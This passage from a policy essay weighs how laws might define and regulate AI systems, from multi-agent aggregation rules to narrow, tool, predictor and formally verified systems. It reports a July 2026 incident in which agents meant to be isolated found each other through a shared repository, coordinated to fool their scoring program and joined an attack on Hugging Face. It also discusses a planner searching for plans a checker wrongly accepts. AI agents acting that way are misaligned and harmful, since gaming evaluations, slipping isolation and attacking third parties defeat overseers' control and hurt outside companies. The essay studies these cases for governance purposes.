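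Drexler's services are mostly products that somebody designs, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are more worried about collections of agents that nobody plans. In their example, one agent finds the news and company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. Businesses have reason to work this way because the best general model costs too much for most jobs, and standard protocols now let agents from different makers find and use each other. With enough such agents, the network could reach general intelligence, which the paper calls "patchwork AGI". This might happen suddenly because of a better coordinating program, or it might happen without a coordinator.

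Tomašev and colleagues describe the result as a "state of affairs", which is awkward for a statute because there is no single system for police to seize. There may also be no clear moment when it begins. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. All five researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they present the patchwork as a hypothesis about future networks. It would become less likely if one general model became so cheap that few people used specialized ones, though they expect specialized models to stay slightly cheaper.

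### The agents that found each other

AI agents have already combined without anyone planning it, though in a narrow field. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to attempt a hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. Some noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages in its folders. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

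The group had many of the features expected of a single system. Many of its agents pursued the same goal of fooling the program that scored their work. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided further. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

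This is good evidence that agents can combine without anyone intending it, but weak evidence for a patchwork of specialists, because the agents ran on a few powerful models and cooperated on one kind of problem. A statute limited to combinations someone had "designed" or "assembled" would not have covered this one.

It is also hard to say whether the system consisted of every agent that OpenAI launched, those that used the message board, or only those that took part in the attack. Only about 50 agents joined the board within the first few hours, and activity on it fell sharply after five days. A full capability evaluation takes longer than five days, so an inspector who began on the first day would have finished after the group had dispersed.

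### Rules for adding systems together

Legislators have long dealt with people who split up their activities to stay below a legal limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add up the deposits they know one customer made in a day. A customer who spreads deposits over a week to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

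Under the Affordable Care Act, a US employer with at least 50 full-time workers must offer health insurance or risk a penalty. An owner cannot avoid this requirement by splitting 90 workers among three companies, because the law counts the staff of commonly controlled companies together. Securities law goes further and can group investors who have no common owner. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must disclose it, and investors who agree to act together count as one person. Three funds with 2% each may therefore have to report as a group.

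An AI statute could borrow all three techniques. The table shows how the possible rules would apply to E, to a firm that rents agents from five vendors and connects them, and to an open network where agents with many owners find and hire one another.

| Systems count as one if they | E | Firm with five vendors | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the same owner | One system | Five systems | One system for each owner |
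| Take their tasks from the same person or company | One system | One system | One system for each owner |
| Work toward a shared goal | One system, if the coordinator's goal counts | One system | A new system for each joint job |
| Exchange messages or share memory | One system | One system | Possibly the whole network |
| Together exceed 10²⁰ operations per second | Far below | Far below | Only if the network is enormous |

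Ownership is the easiest fact to prove, but an ownership test would miss the firm with five vendors, which could assemble the equivalent of D from rented parts. Control works better, as long as the law defines it as the power to set an agent's tasks. If the definition also included the power to switch an agent off, a vendor with 10,000 customers would control every copy it had rented out, and the law would treat the agents of 10,000 unrelated businesses as one system.

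A shared goal comes closest to what people mean by acting as one, but the result depends on how broadly a lawyer describes the goal. If the goal is profit, everything a company does serves it. The invoice agent in E has no information about the larger plan, so the legal test would have to be what its work contributes to, rather than its own goal. That test would also cover two agents with opposed instructions, such as one that drafts a plan and one that looks for faults in it. On an open network, an agent might hire translation, legal and advertising agents to help it enter the German market. The hired agents work only for their fees, and an hour later they are working for someone else.

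Messages leave records, which makes them attractive to inspectors. But *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as several intelligent agents that interact, and a legal rule that broad would join any two companies whose chatbots answered each other's email. A regulator could narrow the rule by looking for groups that mostly talk among themselves. For a set of agents S, let

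w(S) = messages within S / all messages that members of S send or receive.

If E's agents exchange 100,000 messages and 95,000 of them stay inside the group, w is 0.95. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose searching the record of agents' interactions for stable, closely linked groups. However, w doesn't measure danger, since two chess programs that play only each other have a w of 1. It would also be hard to keep up to date, because owners can copy, delete and replace agents while the regulator is counting.

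Aguirre's cap on operations per second adds little here. Suppose each of E's 300 agents has 8 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens per second. Together they perform

300 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 = 4.8 × 10¹⁴

operations per second, about half the full speed of one H100 chip and one two-hundred-thousandth of the cap. A limit low enough to catch E would catch anyone who owned a single good chip. The total is also meaningless until some other rule has determined which agents to add up.

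Control is therefore the best general rule, and it would have covered the July agents, since OpenAI had set all their tasks. A statute could add a structuring offence for anyone who divides a system to avoid the ban. That offence would not cover a developer who built E from narrow agents because they were cheaper. For agents with different owners, the law would need a rule like the one for investors, which usually requires an agreement. But software can cooperate without an agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. So for open networks, the law should test whether the agents actually depend on each other's work to reach a result.

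### Whether the rules would cover every company

One objection is that any rule broad enough to catch E would also catch ordinary software and businesses. A bank runs thousands of programs that are under common control and constantly exchange messages. Drexler points out that large companies already do things no individual can, because they divide work among specialists. With some effort, a lawyer could argue that an airline is a superhuman system that adapts to its environment in ways its founders never specified.

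The objection is not decisive, because counting systems together is not enough to ban them. In the laws on deposits, workers and shares, the total nearly decides the matter, but capabilities cannot be added up the way dollars can. Three agents that each do 30% of the tasks on a list may together do 90%, or only 30% if they all do the same ones. An aggregation rule can therefore determine only what evaluators test as a unit. The bank's programs would count as one system, and that system would be lawful because it could not do what the statute forbids.

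But testing is expensive, and testing every possible combination is impossible. E's 300 agents form 44,850 pairs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible groups. The law would have to limit testing to combinations that people use, and preferably to those in which a program selects which other systems to call and what tasks to give them. This would exclude an office where employees move between forty applications, and a payroll program that always sends the same file to the same bank. It would still include some harmless products, such as a travel assistant that chooses among booking services. Their makers would have to show that the combined system is narrow, which should usually take a few pages.

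Human employees need separate treatment. Tomašev and colleagues admit that counting human help would make the idea of a patchwork trivial, since people with good software can already do almost anything, so they look at what the people contribute. If the agents set the objectives and hire a person only for a specialised or physical job, the group still counts as artificial in a weaker sense. A statute could adopt this by crediting the system with whatever it achieves while no person sets its objectives or divides up the work. Under that test, an airline's work would not be credited to its software as long as human managers ran the company. If a business run entirely by agents could do everything D can, supporters of a ban would have no reason to exempt it for being a company.

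Drexler has a deeper objection to drawing a boundary around a set of agents. He argues that treating two competing agents as a single entity misdescribes them, because a customer who distrusts one can consult the other. This is a good reason not to assume that E has one mind or one purpose. It is a weaker argument against a legal boundary, because the law treats a company as one person even though its employees have separate minds and disagree.

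Still, a crude aggregation rule could discourage safer designs. Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful one, because regulators can record and restrict communication between agents but cannot easily inspect the inside of a model. If the law treated E exactly like D, developers would have no legal incentive to divide the work in a way that inspectors could follow. The regulator could correct for this by testing the group with its internal barriers in place, provided the agents could not remove them. This condition matters because OpenAI had also intended a barrier in the case of the July agents.

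### When nobody intended the combination

For E and the firm with five vendors, responsibility should fall on whoever connected the agents and sets their tasks. Vendors usually cannot know what else a customer has connected, but a vendor should be liable if it sold its agent as part of a prohibited combination, or kept supplying the agent after learning it was being used in one.

Even the firm would be hard to prosecute under ControlAI's draft. Clause 9 punishes someone who "intentionally" deploys or operates a superintelligent system. The firm's staff meant to connect five agents, but they may not have known what the agents could do together, and a court would probably require some knowledge of that. The draft's recklessness offence applies to development, so to use it, prosecutors would have to argue that connecting finished products counts as developing a new one. That reading is reasonable,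 but the draft should make it explicit.

On an open network, the draft may leave nobody to prosecute. Clause 22 extends guilt to individuals who are "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, but here no one has committed the main offence. Similarly, the Home Secretary can give emergency directions under clause 29 only to someone who developed or operates an AI system with a dangerous skill. If the skill belongs to the network and not to any one agent, no one fits that description. Parliament could fix this by letting the Home Secretary direct anyone whose agent contributes materially to the skill.

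Officials would first have to find the owners. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to carry an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would let a machine confirm that an identified legal person stands behind an agent, without revealing who that person is. A court would then need a way to obtain the name.

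Names alone don't show who was at fault. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the many-hands problem and criticizes the AI Act for assuming that regulators can trace a risk to particular actors. Suppose 700 agents with 700 owners jointly cause £70 million of damage. If the bill were split equally, each owner would owe £100,000, even one whose agent only supplied a weather forecast. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable instead of its employees. But a temporary group of agents lacks a firm's bank account and address. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also suggest that agents post a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and that owners carry insurance. Victims could then recover money without first proving who caused what.

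Owners should face criminal liability only after they have been told that the group their agent belongs to is dangerous. A regulator that finds such a group can order each owner to disconnect, and a court can fairly punish an owner who then refuses. The order must also cover any work the agent has passed on to others, or the group will carry on without it. Regulators may still be too slow, since the July agents went from their first messages to an attack in about three days. The operator of a managed marketplace could act faster by automatically slowing or halting transactions when the agents' activity rises suddenly. But the July agents met in a software repository, and the people who ran it had no reason to think they were hosting a network.

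## Defining what stays lawful: narrow and verified systems

A legislature that cannot describe every dangerous system or group of systems could try describing the safe ones. The law would list the kinds of AI that anyone may build and require approval for everything else. Someone would still have to define terms such as "narrow" and "verified", but a system would need approval if nobody could tell whether it was dangerous.

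### Who has to prove what

Under US law, a company can sell most foods without approval, and the government has to show that a product is unsafe before forcing it off the shelves. A new drug, by contrast, stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A ban on a defined class of AI works like food law, while requiring approval for everything outside a permitted list works like drug law.

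If tests of an agent are inconclusive, as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent stays lawful under a ban and the public bears the risk, whereas an approval system keeps it off the market and the developer and its customers bear the loss.

A simple calculation shows when each outcome is better. Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerous, H the harm if the law wrongly allows it, and B the benefit lost if the law wrongly blocks it. Blocking costs less on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

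p > B / (B + H).

If H and B are equal, the law should block the agent when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If H is 999 times B, the law should block it when that probability exceeds 0.1%. Nobody can measure H for a general agent, so a court could not decide cases this way. But the formula helps explain why people disagree about the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a mistake could end civilisation, rather than cause an ordinary product failure, will want developers to remove even small doubts.

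A criminal court cannot convict a developer because of a 0.1% chance that its system is dangerous. An approval system avoids this problem by making it an offence to run a system without a required licence. An agency deals with the scientific doubt beforehand, and the prosecutor has to prove only that the system needed a licence and that the company ran it without one. The licence requirement should therefore depend on something easy to establish, such as training compute.

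The main danger of an approval system is that its permitted list will be too short. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that the definition of AI in its draft treaty may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. An overly broad definition does little harm in that treaty, because most of the duties depend on amounts of computation. But a law that used the same definition and required approval for all unlisted AI could make every spellchecker maker apply for a licence.

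The MIRI draft combines both structures. It restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. For large clusters of chips, the burden falls on the operator, who must switch them off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work.

### Three ways to define a narrow system

Narrow systems are the obvious first entry on a permitted list. A drafter could define them by their training data, output or purpose. A protein-structure predictor is narrow by all three definitions. The difficult case is a contract reader that a company makes by fine-tuning the general model underlying a chatbot.

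| A system is narrow if | A, protein predictor | B, driverless taxi | Contract reader made from C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training data comes from one field | Yes | Yes, unless its developer started with a general model | No |
| It produces one fixed kind of output | Yes | Yes | No, since it writes text |
| Its developer designed it for one purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training data is a good criterion for a ban on development because an inspector can examine it before training starts. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write a phishing email. But the data test excludes many harmless products, since adapting a general model is often cheaper than training a narrow one from scratch. In 2024, Waymo's researchers described an experimental driving model built on Google's general model Gemini. A taxi that ran on such a model would fail the test even though it only drove.

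An output test would allow that taxi, because an inspector could confirm that the software controls only steering, brakes and speed. It could also allow a version of the contract reader that returned one of four risk ratings instead of text. But restricting output does little if users can ask anything. Five yes-or-no answers can pick one of 32 characters, so a user could extract a 1,000-character text from a general model with 5,000 yes-or-no questions. The law would have to restrict the input as well, for example to contracts or camera images. A narrow output, such as the design of a new toxin, can also be dangerous in itself.

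Purpose is the most flexible criterion and the easiest to abuse. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes narrow AI as having "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which developers specifically designed and trained it. The company could honestly describe its contract reader this way, but it could also use the same description for a general agent that it had relabelled as a legal assistant.

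The Chemical Weapons Convention accepts a peaceful purpose only if the types and quantities of a chemical are consistent with that purpose. An AI law could similarly accept a declared purpose only if the system's abilities fit it. A contract reader that could also break into computers would fail this test. Evaluators would then have to test for a few seriously dangerous abilities outside the declared field, which is much easier than measuring generality.

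The contract reader might pass such a test only because fine-tuning had taught it to refuse other requests, and further training could undo that. So the law should treat the product and the weights separately. The company could sell contract reading as an online service that accepts only contracts, while the rules for general models still applied to the weights. If the company published the weights, it would lose the exemption unless testers had tried and failed to restore the model's general abilities.

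### Tool AI and Aguirre's safe harbours

Aguirre wants to keep far more than narrow systems. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he uses "Tool AI" for AI that people can control and use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. His least troublesome examples are an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo. He says that systems with two of his three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) can also be tools, though managing them will take major effort. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing Tool AI to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger.

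Aguirre also allows composite systems that are highly general and capable as a whole, provided that no component comes close to general AI and people can monitor how the parts work together. E, the several hundred narrow agents under a coordinator, could qualify if people stayed in control. Tool AI therefore cannot be defined by the lack of one property. For composite systems the definition depends on control, which for Aguirre means that people stay closely involved in important decisions and that guarantees limit whatever the system does alone. He defines a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it.

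"Human control" would be too vague for a criminal statute, but *Keep the Future Human* builds much of the idea into a liability scheme. Training or operating a system with all three properties would count as "abnormally dangerous", a category US law already applies to activities such as handling explosives. Everyone responsible for the system would be strictly liable for the harm it did, and a victim could recover the whole amount from any of them. A developer who qualified for one of five safe harbours would face ordinary liability instead.

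| Safe harbour | What the developer has to show | Where a dispute is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute | Credible estimates at least ten times below the caps, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in use | Which earlier computations count |
| Weak | Roughly, performance below human experts at the intended tasks | Skills the developer did not intend |
| Narrow | A fixed and limited scope, by design and training | Models adapted from general ones |
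| Passive | Very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification" | Which modifications are modest |
| Guaranteed safe | A proof, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm | Whether the assumptions are true |

To claim most of these harbours, a developer must prepare a safety case that a public agency, or an auditor credentialed by the agency, approves. For the low-compute harbour, the estimates are enough. A developer cannot easily exploit that harbour by fine-tuning or distilling a larger model, because Aguirre counts the base model's training compute toward a fine-tuned model's total and the teacher's toward a distilled model's. If C's model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the contract reader could not use this harbour, although it might qualify as narrow.

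The passive harbour is much stricter than a rule about products as sold, because it also covers modest modifications. Adding a scaffold is a modest modification, so C probably would not qualify.

Under this scheme, a developer that stays outside the harbours faces higher costs but can still release its system if it accepts the liability, unless a judge orders it to stop an activity that clearly endangers the public. Mistakes in the definitions are therefore less harmful than they would be in a ban. A company wrongly refused the narrow harbour would probably buy more insurance instead of closing.

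Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, and no court could compensate anyone after a permanent loss of human control. Aguirre accepts this, so he proposes personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, and licensing in the longer term. Auditors also need oversight, because if developers choose and pay them, they will have the same incentive to please their clients as the agencies that gave risky mortgage bonds high ratings before 2008. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge developers for the work.

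### Predictors that have no goals

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a different kind of permitted system, which they call Scientist AI. It estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents it as a safer alternative to highly capable agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers might build one.

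1. Software labels the training data, separating facts such as measurements and proofs from things that people said. If a web page claims that a drug is harmless, the software records that the page made the claim. The model then has to explain why someone wrote it, and the drug's being harmless is one possible explanation.
2. Developers train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all this evidence. They never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers.
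3. When someone asks a question, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm that answering could cause. If answering raises the estimated odds of a specified harm too far above those of staying silent, the system withholds the answer.

The rule against rewarding consequences is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, because flattery brings about the approval that training rewards. A predictor trained only to fit a fixed set of data has no such incentive.

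Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should be small for harms that require many coordinated errors, but it does not measure them for a real system. It also specifies what the labelling software must achieve without giving a finished algorithm, so a law could not yet exempt Scientist AI as an established technology.

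Still, the training rule would make a good legal criterion because an inspector could read the training code and check whether any reward depended on the effects of the model's answers. C would fail if its developer had trained it on users' ratings, as developers commonly do.

A predictor could nevertheless become part of an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how someone could do this, by asking the predictor what to do to achieve a goal and continually feeding back what happened after each action. A short program could run the loop. At each step, it would list possible actions and choose the action a with the highest value of

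Q(goal | history, a),

where Q is the predictor's estimate of the chance of reaching the goal, given everything so far and that action. With 1,000 candidate actions at each of 20 steps, the program would ask 20,000 questions. The predictor would still have no goals, but the predictor and the program together would pursue one.

Asking a predictor for a plan does not by itself make it an agent. If a doctor asks which of three treatments is most likely to work, she still decides what to do. The system becomes an agent when software chooses the actions, carries them out and then queries the predictor again. The 2025 paper treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how many actions are available to the system. A statute needs a clear threshold, and the most practical one is probably whether a person decides what to do after each prediction. Like every approval rule, this one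 is weak because the person may approve without reading.

The 2026 paper states that its guarantees cover only the predictor, not deliberate misuse, the safety of agentic scaffolds or the interaction of several predictors. A safe harbour for predictors should therefore require the developer to keep the weights secure, leave the guardrail in place and watch for customers who run such loops. Anyone who built an agent from a predictor would need approval for the agent.

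### What a safety certificate would have to state

The most ambitious permitted class consists of systems that come with a proof. In the framework of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets its safety specification according to its world model.

A simplified insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that a patient's blood sugar is 8 millimoles per litre. The specification requires it to stay at 4 or above, and the world model assumes that each unit of insulin lowers it by between 1 and 2. The verifier has to allow for the strongest effect, so it approves a dose of u units only if

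8 − 2u ≥ 4,

which limits the dose to 2 units. It does not matter what kind of software proposed the dose. That is the attraction of the method for F, the planner behind a proof checker, because nobody has to understand the planner to check what it wants to do.

Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding it. A regulator could therefore let a developer use any AI to search for proofs, as long as a small, well-tested program checked them.

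For legal purposes, the certificate would need at least five entries.

| Entry | For the pump | Why the law needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Blood sugar stays at 4 or above | A developer could otherwise prove something trivial |
| Assumptions | Each unit lowers blood sugar by 1 to 2, and the sensor works | A court can compare them with what happened |
| Probability bound | At most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation per patient per year | "Safe" has no exact meaning without a number and a period |
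| Checker | The program and version that checked the proof, and who audited it | A faulty checker makes every certificate worthless |
| Range of use | Adults outside hospital, for two years | The exemption ends where the evidence does |

The certificate should also identify the exact software, because an update could make the proof irrelevant. The agency, not the developer, should set the minimum specification for each use.

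The probability bound should cover all the copies that a developer operates over the whole period, because a small risk per action adds up. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes 3.65 million a year. If its certificate allows a one-in-a-million chance of harm per action, it could cause harm three or four times a year on average, and a thousand copies could do so thousands of times.

It should also cover the chance that the assumptions are false. If V is a violation and A means that all the assumptions hold, then

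P(V) ≤ P(V given A) + P(not A).

The proof limits only the first term on the right. For the pump, that term is zero, so the entire risk comes from patients who respond unusually and sensors that break. The developer has to estimate that risk from clinical data, as the maker of an ordinary pump would.

Engineers can already write such proofs for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will extend them to much larger programs, including the wrappers that control what an AI may do, and perhaps to AI itself. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted the approach in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at its launch. The programme's early plans focused on applications such as running electricity grids, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

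### A proof about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification cannot give the strong guarantees about the physical world that its supporters hope for. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly, and he thinks they cannot do so for the gravest dangers from AI. To prove that a machine will never make harmful DNA, for example, someone would need a model of what any sequence might do inside a human body.

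The pump has the same weakness, because its proof can be valid and still rest on a wrong assumption. If a patient's blood sugar falls by 3 for each unit of insulin, the approved dose of 2 units lowers it from 8 to a dangerous 2.

A developer can make the assumptions more cautious. If the world model assumed a fall of up to 4 per unit, the verifier would approve only 1 unit, and this patient would be safe. But most patients would then get too little insulin. In a field that nobody understands well, the verifier might have to reject every useful action.

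The work on Scientist AI offers a better way to handle uncertainty about the world. A predictor can weigh many possible explanations of the evidence instead of relying on one world model, and become more cautious where those explanations disagree. But Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantee holds relative to what the predictor could conclude from its data, not to the truth. Their theorems do not show whether the data contains enough information to recognise a hazard.

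Defenders of verification can also point out that people have good reason to trust bridges and aircraft, which depend on imperfect models. The comparison is fair for the pump but weaker for F, because a bridge does not search for mistakes in the engineer's calculations. If a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and a planner submits a million different harmful plans, about 100 will pass, even if the planner is only searching for plans that the checker accepts, without any aim of deceiving anyone. A certificate for F should therefore limit how often the planner may try again and require a human investigation after repeated rejections.

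Monitoring can reduce the remaining risk. The pump could stop when blood sugar falls faster than the model allows, and an agent could stop when its observations contradict its assumptions. This works if the harm develops slowly enough to interrupt, but not if a single action does irreversible damage at once.

Dickson's objection is a strong reason to reject a certificate that a system is safe in general, but it is much weaker against a certificate for a limited use, because the developer can test the assumptions behind that certificate against experience.

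### Whether proof exempts test system F

Suppose F proposes to install a software patch in a hospital. The specification might require that the patch delete no patient records and never interrupt a ventilator. Engineers can describe the relevant computers fairly precisely, so the checker might be able to verify that the patch meets both requirements. Now suppose F wants to email the hospital's director to persuade her to buy a new system. Nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how she will react or what the hospital will do afterwards. If the specification covers those effects, F cannot supply a proof, so the checker blocks the email.

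So F may be able to plan in as many fields as D, the general agent, but it can act only in those where engineers have good models. Its certificate would list the fields where it can act, and legally F would resemble a collection of narrow systems. This makes F much safer to permit but less useful than its supporters might hope.

A second, different check could widen the range somewhat. *AI Safety* (2026) also gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes a software patch. It describes Scientist AI's predictor as a supervisor that forecasts the consequences of such actions, and recommends combining the predictor with independent verification. If a proof checker and a predictor each missed 1% of harmful actions, together they would miss only 0.01%, provided their errors were unrelated. The errors might well be related if both relied on the same mistaken data about the hospital.

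Whether any of this exempts F depends on the law.

| Law | Building F's planner | Operating F with its checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on general agents with no exemption | Prohibited if the law covers development | Prohibited |
| Aguirre's tiers, below the compute caps | Needs approval in advance | Needs approval, with the proofs as evidence |
| Aguirre's tiers, above a cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |
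| MIRI draft, new planner above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without a special exemption | Impossible without that exemption |
| MIRI draft, planner older than the treaty | Already built | Apparently permitted |

Aguirre's compute caps would apply even to a fully verified system, although he suggests that an international agency could raise the training cap once developers could supply provable guarantees. The first developer that wanted to build a verified system above a cap would therefore need governments to raise it before starting.

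Besides existing models and small training runs, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft leaves much other work lawful. It encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the research does not advance general abilities. Chip factories could keep operating under supervision.

The draft does not name verified systems among its exemptions. Officials could add them under a general power to exempt activities they consider safe, but either the United States or China could veto this. The team's suggested conditions for ending the halt apply to the whole field, so a developer with a sound proof for one system would not meet them. Those conditions may include years of success in aligning AI with human intentions, wide agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on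 misuse.

The draft limits training much more than use, which leads to an odd result. Someone could apparently put an existing model in a scaffold and run it as D without any proof, while a developer who wanted to train a larger planner and prove each of its actions safe would need an exemption. The team accepts this because it considers today's models much less dangerous than their successors.
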